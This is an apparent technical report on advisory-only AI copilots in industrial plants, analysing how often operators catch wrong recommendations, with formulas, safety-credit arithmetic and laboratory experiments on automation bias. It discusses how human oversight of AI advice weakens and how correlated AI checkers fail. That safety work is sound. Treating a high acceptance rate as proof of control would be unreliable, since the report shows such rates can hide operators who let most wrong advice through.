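# Advisory AI in industrial plants when operators accept nearly every recommendation

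## What an advisory-only boundary is and how advice reaches the plant

Under an advisory-only boundary, an AI system can recommend changes to the people who run an industrial plant, but only a human can make them. The software reads temperatures, flows and pressures, calculates that an adjustment would save fuel or prevent a fault, and displays the suggestion on a screen. An operator then makes the adjustment or doesn't. Refineries, chemical works, power stations and water utilities can all use AI this way. The appeal is that a model's error cannot move a valve by itself.

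Suppose an operator accepts 97 of every 100 recommendations. The operator still makes every change and can refuse any of them, but the model's output would be a better guide to the plant's next setting than asking the operator. The acceptance rate, meaning the share of all recommendations that the operator carries out or approves, isn't enough to show who is controlling the plant. If three recommendations in 100 are wrong and the operator refuses exactly those three, the human check works perfectly. If the operator instead refuses three good ones and carries out the three wrong ones, the result is worse than having no check, yet the acceptance rate is still 97 percent. The difference is whether the wrong recommendations are stopped, which depends on where along the path from sensor to valve something can stop them.

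### How plant control works

The basic unit of plant control is the control loop. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes the loop in terms of three devices. (Operational technology means computers that monitor or act on physical equipment.) A sensor measures something, such as the temperature in a reactor. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, or target value, and computes a correction. An actuator, often a valve or a motor, carries out the correction. The loop then repeats, with each cycle taking anywhere from milliseconds to minutes. Loops can also nest, so that one loop's result becomes the setpoint of another, and a single change near the top may shift many valves further down.

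Operators watch all this from a console and change setpoints there. In steady running they have little reason to touch a valve directly, since the controllers do that faster and more evenly than a person could. Operators influence the plant mainly by choosing setpoints, so an AI system that recommends setpoints is advising them on the choice they are there to make.

Hazardous processes usually also have a safety shutdown system, with its own sensors and logic, that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a fixed limit. It is there in case everything else fails, including the people running the plant.

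"Open loop" and "closed loop" each have two meanings. NIST uses the control engineering sense, in which a closed-loop system's output feeds back into its input and an open-loop system runs on established settings. In discussions of AI advice, a system is open loop if a person carries out the actions it computes and closed loop if it carries them out itself. A plant can therefore run an AI adviser in open loop on top of hundreds of ordinary controllers that are closed loops in NIST's sense. From here on, this report uses the second meaning.

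### One recommendation, from sensor to valve

In a hypothetical example, a reactor has a setpoint of 180 °C, and a copilot (an AI assistant that follows the process and proposes changes) suggests raising it to 184 °C to improve yield. Errors can enter, and can be stopped, at each of these points.

1. Data come in from thermometers, flow meters and perhaps this morning's laboratory sample. A thermometer that has drifted 3 degrees low introduces an error straight away, because the reactor is really at 183 °C. A second thermometer, with software that compares the two, can stop it.
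2. The model computes its answer. It can be wrong even on perfect data, for instance if the plant has changed its catalyst since the model's training. A hard limit on what the software may propose, say nothing above 186 °C, stops wild errors and lets plausible ones through.
3. The display shows the recommendation, maybe with a reason and a predicted gain. It may be twenty minutes old by now, or rest on an input that has gone missing. A time stamp and a warning about bad data help, if somebody reads them.
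4. The operator checks. This works only if the operator has evidence that the model hasn't already used. If the supporting chart comes from the drifted thermometer, the chart will agree with the recommendation, and an operator who studies it with great care learns nothing.
5. The operator types 184 into the console. Here a fresh error can enter, such as 194, or the right number in the wrong loop. Entry limits in the control system can refuse the first of these.
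6. The controller opens the steam valve and the temperature climbs. With the faulty thermometer, the reactor settles at 187 °C while the console reads 184. Alarms, a prompt reversal by the operator and finally the shutdown system can still limit the damage.

The controller does the same thing with 184 whether the operator thought hard about the number or copied it. Most of the barriers in the list are engineered and work equally well whether or not the operator is paying attention. The fourth barrier, which the advisory-only boundary adds, depends on the operator's attention.

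How much depends on that check varies from case to case. Suppose the analyser that measures the chlorine left in a water works' treated water reads too high, so the copilot proposes cutting the chlorine dose. The advice reaches the console by the same path as before, but this time no vessel overheats. The low-chlorine alarm does not sound because it relies on the faulty analyser. The shutdown system may not respond either, since it covers only hazards that its designers foresaw and equipped it to measure. The under-disinfected water looks normal as it leaves the works. An operator who tests a sample by hand before cutting the dose will catch the error, but it is unclear whether anyone else would.

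### By hand, on one click, or unless vetoed

Engineers usually use a ten-level scale to describe how much a machine does. The scale comes from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), which reviewed how people and computers might share the remote control of underwater vehicles. The wording below follows a later version in *Automation*, a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard for human factors.

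| Level | What the machine does | What this means in a plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | The operator works alone |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Advice carried out by hand |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Advice carried out by hand |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Advice carried out by hand |
| 5 | Executes the action if the user approves | Advice executed on one click |
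| 6 | Allows a limited time to veto, then executes | Action unless vetoed |
| 7 | Executes, then informs the user | Closed loop |
| 8 | Executes, and informs the user only on request | Closed loop |
| 9 | Executes, and informs the user only if the system decides it is necessary | Closed loop |
| 10 | Acts without human intervention | Closed loop |

Under a strict advisory-only boundary, the operator carries out advice by hand, so the AI system needs no write access, which is the technical ability to change setpoints, valve positions or control logic. With one-click execution, the operator presses "approve" and the software writes the new setpoint. A human still decides, but the software now has write access, and only code that waits for the click prevents it from acting without approval, so calling this arrangement "advisory" is a stretch. Under action unless vetoed, the software announces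 a change and makes it after a countdown, and the operator can only object before the time runs out.

If the operator leaves the screen for ten minutes to deal with a failed pump, advice that must be typed in or accepted with a click expires. Under a veto rule, all the advice issued during that time takes effect, because silence counts as consent. An operator who is present but approves everything lets all the advice through under all three arrangements.

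Typing in a recommended value and clicking to approve it also take different amounts of effort. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort. Annotation is very different from running a reactor, but in a plant, too, the interface affects which choice is easier. Accepting a recommendation takes more work than ignoring it when operators must enter the value manually, whereas an approve button makes accepting easy, especially if "reject" opens a box that demands a reason.

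The FAA standard recommends that automation go no further than suggesting a preferred action (level 4) when a task carries greater uncertainty and risk. An approve button for a risky setpoint change is one level above that limit. However, the recommendation is for aviation systems and is not binding on refineries.

A single ladder of automation levels doesn't show which parts of a task are automated. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed in 2000 that designers consider four stages of a task separately: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding on an action, and carrying the action out. The machine can do more or less of the work at each stage. A copilot that proposes one setpoint automates most of the first three stages and none of the fourth, so the advisory-only boundary restricts automation only at the last stage. An operator who used to read the trends and form a view may now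 do neither before judging the copilot's recommendation.

Vendors currently sell both systems that only advise operators and systems that act on the plant themselves. Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) describes the company's Ovation Virtual Advisor, which answers operators' questions from system documentation and plant history, flags faults in workstations and controllers, and suggests remedies, but does not change the control logic. Ford (2026), writing for Honeywell in *Industrial AI Is Ready for More Authority*, treats advice as an early stage. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, a Honeywell assistant predicted potential alarm incidents up to 10 minutes ahead and left the response to operators. In a pilot at Borouge's Ruwais site, an AI agent found and corrected abnormal situations with minimal operator oversight.

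Ford argues that each step supplies the evidence for the next, since operators can see whether the recommendations match the actual process. This is reasonable if operators check the recommendations. If they accept nearly all of them unexamined, a long record of accepted advice is weak evidence of whether the advice was good, and a plant that uses that record to justify closing the loop is relying on the model's own output as evidence for the model.

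### The names for what goes wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated recommendation replace one's own examination of the evidence. Complacency is checking an automated function too little because one assumes it works. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention to each request when a person must approve many of them. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that a person stops, and it can be very low where people approve actions one prompt at a time. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, about the company's AI coding tool, reports that human reviewers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands in a controlled experiment.

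The resulting mistakes are of two kinds. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation, like the cut in the chlorine dose. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated system did not flag it. An acceptance step can stop only commission errors. If the copilot does not detect a leaking heat exchanger, the operator has no recommendation to reject and the approval log has no entry for it.

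People can also rely on automation too little. The FAA standard lists disuse, which means ignoring automation or turning it off, alongside misuse through bias and complacency. An operator who keeps rejecting sound advice has a high override rate (the share of recommendations rejected or changed) and may therefore look vigilant, even though the plant runs worse than it could.

### The joint guidance of December 2025

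*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) is the nearest thing to an official position on these arrangements. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote it with Australia's Cyber Security Centre (ACSC) and seven partner bodies: the NSA's AI security centre, the FBI, and the national cyber security agencies of Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. Following it is voluntary.

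The agencies tell plant owners to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, citing safety and delays in the AI's response. They urge caution with systems that influence control directly, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. They say large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. For more passive systems that only make recommendations, they suggest feeding the recommendations into the plant's existing change management process, in which staff propose, review and record a change before it takes effect.

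Change-management review suits a proposal to replace a bearing or move an operating limit, but it works much less well for a copilot that makes forty setpoint suggestions a shift, because nobody will hold a review for each one. A plant could instead put the permitted range of moves through change management once, but each move within that range would again depend on the operator's check.

CISA and its partners warn that this check can weaken, because operators who rely too heavily on AI can miss critical safety information when the AI misses it, and can lose the skills they need to run equipment by hand. Medicine provides some evidence of this loss of skill. Bengio and colleagues report that clinicians' ability to detect tumours unaided had fallen by about 6 percent three months after AI support was introduced. The remedies in the guidance are mostly training and clear procedures, including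 practice at checking AI output against other sensors or the operator's own senses. This is good advice, and it addresses the problem of the drifted thermometer. But CISA and its partners also rely on human oversight to detect and correct the AI's errors, and so one of their main safeguards is one they warn can weaken with use.

It gives no threshold for when that has happened. CISA does ask owners to set thresholds for falling back to non-AI systems, but its example is AI output that drops below performance and safety limits. Its recommended performance indicators measure the AI's effectiveness, and its sample audit trail records the system's timestamps, inputs and outputs but not the operator's response. A plant could follow all of this and still not know whether its operators had stopped any wrong recommendations in a year. Where operators enter the values by hand, the control system's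 log will show each change under an operator's name.

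## How much risk a human acceptance step removes

Such a log gives a plant its acceptance rate, but how much safety the operator adds depends on other quantities. Let p be the share of recommendations that are wrong, meaning that the plant would be better off ignoring them. Let a_r be the chance that the operator accepts a right recommendation, and a_w the chance that the operator accepts a wrong one. The acceptance rate A is then

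A = (1 − p)·a_r + p·a_w

If the software carried out its own advice, a share p of all recommendations would turn into wrong actions. When an operator must accept each recommendation first, the share is p·a_w. The acceptance step therefore leaves a fraction a_w of the risk and removes the rest. Nuclear safety analysts use the same calculation when one worker checks another's work. In *Human Reliability Analysis (HRA) Training Course*, written for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Boring and Gertman (2016) multiply the probability of the original error by the probability that the checker fails to detect it.

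### Two operators with the same acceptance rate

Suppose a copilot makes 10,000 recommendations and 100 of them are wrong. Operator X accepts 98 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones. Operator Y accepts 97.2 percent of the right ones and 86.4 percent of the wrong ones.

| | Operator X | Operator Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 9,702 | 9,623 |
| Right advice rejected | 198 | 277 |
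| Wrong advice accepted | 10 | 86 |
| Wrong advice stopped | 90 | 14 |
| Acceptance rate | 97.1% | 97.1% |

Y lets through more than eight times as many wrong actions as X, but a manager comparing their acceptance rates would see no difference. Only 1 percent of recommendations here are wrong, so catching all of them rather than none would lower an operator's acceptance rate by just one percentage point. A small difference in how often operators reject good recommendations is enough to hide that.

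Y also uses some judgment, stopping 14 of the 100 wrong recommendations, whereas someone who rejected the same number of recommendations at random would have stopped about 3. Y's a_w of 0.864 is the value measured for reviewers of AI coding commands in the experiment that Anthropic reported. Trained operators in process-control experiments have done better, accepting 36 to 50 percent of wrong advice, but that is still far from X's rate.

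### What a high acceptance rate can prove

The acceptance rate does become informative when there are more wrong recommendations than rejections. Take 1,000 recommendations of which 5 percent are wrong, and an operator who accepts 97 percent. There are 50 wrong recommendations and only 30 that the operator didn't carry out. Even if all 30 were wrong, the other 20 wrong ones went through, so the operator accepted at least 40 percent of the wrong advice. The general version follows from the formula for A, because a_r can't be larger than 1:

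a_w ≥ 1 − (1 − A)/p

This is an optimistic lower bound because it assumes that the operator never rejects a good recommendation. If the operator in this example also rejected 2 percent of the good recommendations, they would account for 19 of the 30 rejections. Only 11 wrong recommendations would be stopped, and a_w would be 78 percent.

The minimum share of wrong advice that the operator accepts rises quickly as the copilot gives more wrong advice or the operator accepts more recommendations. At 97 percent acceptance and 10 percent wrong advice, it is 70 percent. At 99 percent acceptance and 5 percent wrong advice, it is 80 percent. At 97 percent acceptance and 1 percent wrong advice, the formula gives a negative number, so the operator could be accepting any share of the wrong advice, from none to all. This is why X and Y could be so different.

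To use the bound, a plant needs an estimate of p that doesn't come from the operators' decisions. Engineers could review a random sample of recommendations, including accepted ones, and judge each with hindsight. Estimating a_w directly takes more, such as seeding wrong recommendations. Sometimes the supplier has already provided the figures for the bound. If a brochure reports 95 percent accuracy and 97 percent operator acceptance on the same recommendations, the bound implies that operators accepted at least two in every five wrong ones.

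### The price of rejecting good advice

So far the sums have treated rejection as free. Let L be the loss from carrying out a wrong recommendation and G the gain that the plant forgoes when the operator rejects a right one. Automatic execution costs p·L per recommendation. With the operator in between, the cost is p·a_w·L + (1 − p)(1 − a_r)·G. The human filter makes results worse than automatic execution when

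(1 − p)(1 − a_r)·G > p(1 − a_w)·L

The benefit lost by rejecting good advice was greater than the harm avoided. X rejects 198 good recommendations and 90 bad ones, so X's review is worthwhile only if a wrong action does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a right one does good. Y rejects 277 good recommendations and 14 bad ones, so for Y the ratio has to be above about 20.

Suppose the copilot tunes a furnace to save fuel, and a right move is worth $200 while a wrong one costs $2,000. Under automatic execution, the 100 wrong moves cost $200,000. X reduces the total to about $60,000, while Y raises it to about $228,000, not counting the cost of Y's time. If a wrong move instead costs $50,000 because it can damage the furnace lining, the loss is $5 million under automatic execution and about $4.4 million with Y. Y is then worth having, though most of the loss remains.

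A human filter can make a plant less safe, because some right advice is protective, such as a recommendation to cut the feed before a reaction runs away. If ignoring such advice does as much damage as following a wrong recommendation, even X makes matters worse, because the 198 right recommendations rejected outnumber the 90 wrong ones. The loss is smaller where the copilot can repeat a rejected suggestion an hour later and nothing has happened in the meantime.

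A more accurate copilot also increases the share of good recommendations among those the operator rejects. If only 10 of the 10,000 recommendations are wrong and X's habits don't change, X rejects 9 of the wrong ones and 200 good ones.

### What the plant's own safety arithmetic allows

Process plants already have a method for counting protections, called layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA). Engineers estimate how often something starts to go wrong, multiply by each protective layer's probability of failure on demand (the chance that it fails when needed), and compare the result with a target frequency. For an operator who approves recommendations, the demand is a wrong recommendation and the failure is accepting it, so the probability of failure on demand is a_w.

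If a copilot recommends a change that would overpressure a vessel once a year, and the shutdown system fails one time in 100, the vessel is overpressured once in 100 years, assuming the operator never catches the error. If the engineers assume the operator accepts one in 10 of these recommendations, the calculated figure is once in 1,000 years. If the operator is in fact Y, who accepts about 86% of them, the true figure is once in about 116 years.

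The 0.1 is the conventional failure probability for an operator's response to an alarm. *Evaluating Human Response to An Alarm for LOPA or Safety Studies* equates one LOPA credit with this value and describes a tool for testing whether a given response qualifies for that credit. The UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, sets a similar limit in *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, under which an alarm and the response to it can count as a low-integrity function that cuts risk by a factor of up to 10. A plant that claims a larger reduction has to treat the whole arrangement, including the operator, as a safety instrumented system, the category that covers automatic shutdown systems.

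Operator X, with an a_w of 0.10, would just earn that credit. Not everyone grants it. Process Improvement Institute's *LOPA and Human Factors*, from a process-safety consultancy, says that some companies give a human layer no credit at all, partly because human error rates are so hard to measure on site. Logerot (2022), in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?*, asks whether plants do enough to ensure that the operator's response really has a 90 percent chance of success. (An IPL is an independent protection layer.)

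To earn the credit, a layer must also be independent of whatever started the trouble and of the other layers. It must be able to stop the accident in time, the plant must keep it in working order, and somebody must have shown that it performs as claimed. The French risk institute INERIS likewise examines independence, efficiency and response time when it assesses human barriers. Process Improvement Institute (2011) adds that the operator must be physically able to perform the action, and notes that operators almost always have other tasks under way when an alarm comes in.

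An approver may have more time than somebody answering an alarm, because nothing moves until the operator types or clicks, except under a veto countdown. But an approver has less help detecting a problem. The functions that HSE describes begin with a sensor and an annunciator, which tell the operator that something is wrong. No alarm sounds for a wrong recommendation, and it looks like the 99 good ones before it. A figure of 0.1 for people whom an alarm has just alerted is therefore a poor guide to people who have to notice the problem unprompted.

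Independence is the hardest condition to meet. *HSE Experience of Incorporating Human Reliability into LOPA and SIL Analysis* (Chambers, 2016) lists cases in which HSE would refuse the credit, including an operator who relies on the control system's own sensor and annunciator. An approver who judges the copilot's advice on the usual screen, using the same measurements as the copilot, is in that position, as was the operator with the drifted thermometer. Other demands on the operator's time also invalidate the claim, and few control-room operators have none.

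A human response can still count as a protection layer. Process Improvement Institute (2026) analyzes a plant that draws liquid from a set of storage spheres, where the hazard is an operator who fails to switch away from a nearly empty sphere in time. The analysis gives no credit for the ordinary level reading and its alarm, because the operator was already relying on that reading and it is part of the cause. It does accept a possible human layer in which an operator has more than 60 minutes to respond to a low-level alarm from the safety system's own transmitters. The operator may be the same person in both cases, but the second alarm comes from a different instrument, so the operator may learn something new from it.

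Chambers notes that UK guidance counts operator actions as part of the basic control system, the equipment and arrangements that run the process day to day. Approving setpoints is one such action, so the approver is part of the system that can fail. According to Chambers, tank filling before the 2005 explosion at the Buncefield fuel depot relied on operators both to control the filling and to reduce its risk. Afterwards the operators kept both jobs, and the depots gained an electromechanical final layer of protection.

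### How shared information weakens a checker

LOPA treats independence as a yes-or-no condition, but human reliability analysts can also quantify partial dependence. In *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications*, Swain and Guttmann (1980) set out five levels of dependence between one task and the next as part of their Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). The THERP equations take k, the probability that a checker would fail when working independently, and give the probability that the checker fails once the first task has gone wrong.

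| Dependence | Chance that the checker fails too | If k = 0.01 | If k = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Swain and Guttmann wrote these for human tasks, so applying them to a copilot and its approver is an analogy. If the analogy holds, the third column gives a_w for an operator who would miss one error in 100 when working alone. At high dependence, this operator would let half the wrong advice through.

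The last two columns show how little extra care helps when the checker is not independent. An independent checker who becomes ten times as reliable misses a tenth as many errors. At high dependence the improvement is too small to see, because nearly all the failures come from causes shared with the original mistake. An operator with k = 0.01 keeps the LOPA credit of 0.1 at low dependence but loses it at moderate dependence.

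Analysts choose the level of dependence by judgement. Swain and Guttmann advise them to assume more dependence when two tasks are close together in space and time or serve the same function, and to take the higher level when in doubt. They illustrate the range with a tax return. A firm that prepares the return from a customer's records depends completely on them, so an incorrect but believable expense goes through unchecked. If the customer also works out the return separately, the two sets of arithmetic are independent. When a customer rechecks their own sums, dependence is high if they repeat them in the same order and low if they add the columns upwards the second time. Waiting a day clears the arithmetic from memory, but someone who misread an ambiguous instruction will probably misread it again.

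An approver looking at a drifted thermometer is in the position of the tax firm.

It is unclear how far to trust the equations, because the fractions in them (a twentieth, a seventh and a half of the way from k to certain failure) are judgements. Swain and Guttmann discarded an earlier scheme that used roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters because it put low dependence too far from zero dependence. Yang and Park (2026) say in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* that the current values never had a documented technical basis, although analysts have used them unchanged for more than four decades.

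Yang and Park tried to estimate the degree of dependence from trials in which student operators started up a simulated nuclear plant. Their estimates for eight pairs of actions ranged from about 20 to 100 percent, compared with 5 percent for THERP's low level. Only the two pairs at 100 percent matched on all six factors the researchers coded, including screen area and procedure page. The evidence is thin because each estimate rests on one or two double failures in 12 to 16 trials. The list also includes only pairs with at least one double failure, so it probably overstates dependence. Still, the results don't support assuming low dependence for two actions on the same screen.

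A plant could use a second AI system as the checker, but its errors might not be independent of the first system's. *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (Tan, 2026) cites a study by Kim and colleagues that found substantially correlated errors across more than 350 language models. The errors of the larger and more accurate models were highly correlated even when the models came from different providers.

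### What the formula leaves out

A single a_w counts all wrong recommendations equally. Operator X accepts 10 of the 100 wrong recommendations. If those 10 could each rupture a vessel and the other 90 would only have wasted some steam, X has stopped 90 percent of the errors without reducing the risk of a rupture. A plant that cares about severe outcomes needs a separate a_w for severe errors, which it will have to estimate from far fewer cases.

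The chance of acceptance also varies with how the advice is wrong. Swain and Guttmann consider a technician who has set up test equipment incorrectly and is about to use it to recalibrate three instruments. If the resulting error is small, they assume that the technician always adjusts the first instrument without suspecting anything. If it is large, they estimate a 10 percent chance of this. These figures are also judgements, but it is plausible that operators catch large errors more often. This matters for a plant with hard limits on what the copilot may propose, because those limits stop the errors that an operator would most likely have caught. A catch rate measured on all errors therefore overstates how much protection the operator adds to the limits.

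The product p·a_w also leaves out how long a mistake lasts. A wrong setpoint that the operator reverses after ten minutes may do no harm, while one that stands until the next shift may ruin a batch. Swain and Guttmann account for duration in an example with a backup diesel generator. A technician forgets to put the generator back in service one time in 100, and an inspector misses that one time in 10, so the generator stays out of service after one weekly test in 1,000. A further check four days later, which misses the fault 5 percent of the time, cuts the expected share of time out of service from 0.001 to 0.0006. Checking again after a change can therefore reduce harm even if the original approval caught no errors.

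The comparison with automatic execution also assumes that p is the same in both cases, which may be wrong. Engineers who know that a person will review every recommendation may allow the copilot a wider range of moves, or test it less before release, than if it acted alone. Operator Y's review can offset only a small increase in wrong recommendations. If their share rises by 16 percent, from 1 in 100 to about 1.16 in 100, as many wrong actions reach the plant as if the more cautious version had run without review.

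## Why trained operators follow wrong advice in process-control experiments

The share of wrong advice that operators accept, a_w, is hard to measure in a working plant because nobody has marked the wrong recommendations in advance. In a laboratory, researchers can insert a wrong recommendation and see how people respond. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, did this with a simulated process and also varied how much of the work the machine did. Some participants carried out the advice by hand, while others only confirmed it and the machine carried it out. The experiment therefore tests fairly directly whether an advisory-only boundary helps people stop errors.

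### One wrong diagnosis after 18 right ones

The simulation, AutoCAMS 2.0, represents the life-support system of a remote space capsule. Automatic controllers keep oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range while the operator watches. Occasionally a part fails, such as a valve that sticks open or a faulty sensor, and a master alarm lights up. The operator has to work out which of nine possible faults has occurred and choose the matching repair from a menu. If the choice is wrong, the alarm stays red. Each repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the affected subsystem by hand.

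The readings that identify a fault are hidden until the operator clicks on a tank, flow meter or history graph, which opens it for ten seconds. Operators can identify most faults from two to four readings, but for the hardest ones they must also try a control action and watch the effect. They must also log the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on an icon that appears about twice a minute, so checking readings always takes time from other tasks.

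Fifty-six engineering students learned the system in a four-and-a-half-hour session, and all passed a test on it. Manzey and colleagues then randomly assigned them to four groups of 14. One group worked without help. The other three had an automated aid that named the fault when the alarm went off. The aid did only this for the diagnosis-only group. For the action-list group, it also listed the steps to take, which participants carried out themselves, as they would under an advisory-only boundary. For the execution group, it carried out the whole plan once the participant confirmed it, which amounts to one-click approval.

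The experimenters told everyone with an aid that it was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid then got 18 diagnoses right in a row over three 40-minute blocks before getting the next one wrong.

| Group | Got the 19th fault wrong | Average time to identify a fault when the aid was right | Average time oxygen was out of range |
|---|---|---|---|
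| Manual | 1 of 14 (7.1%) | no aid | no aid |
| Diagnosis only | 6 of 14 (42.9%) | 28.3 s | 142.5 s |
| Action list | 7 of 14 (50%) | 28.5 s | 137.6 s |
| Execution once confirmed | 5 of 14 (35.7%) | 20.9 s | 103.1 s |

Of the 42 people with an aid, 18 followed its wrong diagnosis. This gives an a_w of 0.43, with a wide 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.29 to 0.58 because the sample was small. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 people working manually did so.

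Manzey and colleagues had expected more of these errors with more automation, but they found no significant difference between the aids. This is weak evidence that the aids were equally risky, because in a group of 14 one person changes the error rate by seven percentage points, so the study could have missed a fairly large difference. Still, half the people who had to carry out the advice by hand followed it when it was wrong, and there is no sign in the figures that the manual step protected them.

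Their overall acceptance rate would not have shown how often they followed wrong advice. The groups with an aid diagnosed almost 100 percent of the other 18 faults correctly, so they must have accepted nearly all the right advice. If they accepted all of it and 43 percent of the wrong advice, their overall acceptance rate was 97 percent, the same as that of Operators X and Y.

### What the aids improved, and what they cost

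The advice was still worth having. Counting all 19 faults, people with an aid diagnosed about 98 percent correctly, compared with about 91 percent for the manual group during the same blocks.

The experiment also suggests roughly how often an aid must be wrong before people do better without it. If people follow all of the right advice and 43 percent of the wrong advice, they misdiagnose a share 0.43p of all faults, where p is the share of advice that is wrong. Working alone, they misdiagnose about 9 percent, so the aid would do net harm only if p were above about 0.21. By then people would have seen it fail many times and would probably check more carefully.

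People were fastest with the aid that carried out its recommendation once they confirmed it, partly because the machine stabilised the oxygen for them. They also identified faults about seven seconds sooner. All three aids gave the same diagnosis at the same moment, but this group accepted it more quickly. For the most complex faults, they tended to skip the trial control actions that would have told two similar faults apart.

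In the final block, Manzey and colleagues removed the aids and everyone worked by hand again. Diagnosis had not suffered, and participants identified faults faster than they had at the start. Those who had been carrying out the actions themselves kept the oxygen in range better than in the first block, while the execution group did slightly worse. Manzey and colleagues call the signs of skill loss weak, and the significant result comes from pooling the diagnosis-only and action-list groups. Skill loss is still plausible, because the execution group had gone two hours without practice.

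This experiment offers some evidence that limiting a system to giving advice helps keep operators in practice, but no evidence that carrying out the advice by hand makes them better at noticing when it is wrong.

### Looking without seeing

The simulation's log of every reading that each participant opened does not support the obvious explanation for the 18 errors, that people stopped checking. While the aid was working, participants opened 93.5 percent of the readings they needed to confirm a diagnosis, with no significant decline from block to block. The figure was 97.6 percent for the simplest faults and 91.1 percent for the most complex. Participants did cut back on readings that were useful but not essential.

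When the aid gave the wrong diagnosis, 18 people followed it. Seven of them had skipped at least one reading needed to detect the error. The other 11 had opened all the necessary readings but ordered the repair anyway.

Manzey and colleagues found that, during the run of correct diagnoses, participants who would later catch the aid's error spent about the same time on each reading as those who would miss it. When the readings contradicted the aid, those who caught the error slowed down, while those who missed it kept to their usual pace. They call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice an object their eyes rest on. They doubt that the participants who missed the error saw the contradiction and decided to trust the aid, because the readings were unambiguous to anyone with their training and people weighing conflicting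 evidence would be expected to pause.

The timing is suggestive but not conclusive. Anyone who notices a contradiction will slow down, so the extra time may just be a result of noticing, and it doesn't explain why the other operators failed to notice. An operator who misread a number or forgot the normal value would also have kept up the usual pace.

These 11 people did what they had been trained to do, so a plant supervisor who checked the log to see whether they had opened the relevant trends before acting would have found nothing wrong.

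### After the aid has failed once

Manzey and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out what people who follow wrong advice are aware of, and how experience with an aid changes their behaviour. All 88 participants were engineering students, and all used the version of the aid that carried out the repair once the user confirmed it. Every participant received a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, some after five correct diagnoses and others after 20. Half of the participants had also received one at the beginning.

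| Followed the wrong diagnosis at the end | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| Aid had never failed before | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| Aid had failed once, at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Of the 44 people who had never seen the aid fail, 9 (about 20 percent) followed its wrong diagnosis, compared with 2 of the 44 who had seen it fail. The number of correct diagnoses in a row made no significant difference, though Manzey and colleagues had expected it to.

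Participants in the two longer sessions rated their trust in the aid on a ten-point scale. When the aid worked at first, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell to slightly below its starting level after the aid's first error. When the aid failed at the outset, trust dropped immediately, took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover, and never reached the other group's level. Participants who saw the early failure did not check less as their trust returned. Over the whole session they opened 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0 percent for the other group. That gap looks too small to explain a fourfold difference in errors, so they may also have read more attentively.

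Plant operators won't necessarily learn from wrong advice the way AutoCAMS participants do. In AutoCAMS, a wrong repair leaves the alarm red, so participants discover within about a minute that the aid was wrong. In a plant, a setpoint that is slightly too high may reduce yield slightly for a week without anyone tracing the loss to the copilot. Operators can go through several such failures and still feel that the copilot has always been reliable.

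To learn why people had followed the wrong diagnosis, the experimenters stopped the simulation as soon as each participant had decided. They asked which readings the person had opened and what these had shown. Manzey and colleagues distinguish three routes to a commission error among the 11 people who made one:

- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these said that the nitrogen flow had been normal when it had been much lower.
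- One had opened the readings, could report the contradiction, and followed the aid regardless. He had no clear reason to give.

Of the 77 people who had caught the error, only four had trouble recalling the readings. This is better evidence for looking without seeing than the timing was, although it comes from four people. The aid's diagnosis implied a normal nitrogen flow, so the three who reported one may have seen what they expected, or they may have read the number correctly and misremembered it a moment later because of the diagnosis they had just confirmed.

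The 20 percent in this experiment is well below the 43 percent in the first, and Bahner and colleagues had earlier found between 21 and 75 percent on nearly the same task. A plant therefore cannot look up a single value of a_w for trained people to use in its safety calculations. Even the best result here would be a weak basis for a safety credit. Two errors among 44 people is 4.5 percent, which is below the conventional 0.1, but the confidence interval reaches about 15 percent.

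### Tired operators and missing advice

If inattention causes these errors, tired people might make more of them. Manzey's laboratory in Berlin tested this with 32 students, who used AutoCAMS once during the day and once between four and eight in the morning, after more than 20 hours awake. The aid gave its first wrong diagnosis at the end of the second session, which fell at night for half the students. Seven of the 16 students in the daytime session followed it, compared with 1 of the 16 in the night session.

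The tired students had worked harder at checking. They opened 97 percent of the necessary readings at night, compared with 92 percent by day, and spent about three seconds longer on each diagnosis. But they responded more slowly to the pop-up icon as the night went on and reported more effort, and those who had used the execution aid had particular trouble returning to manual control.

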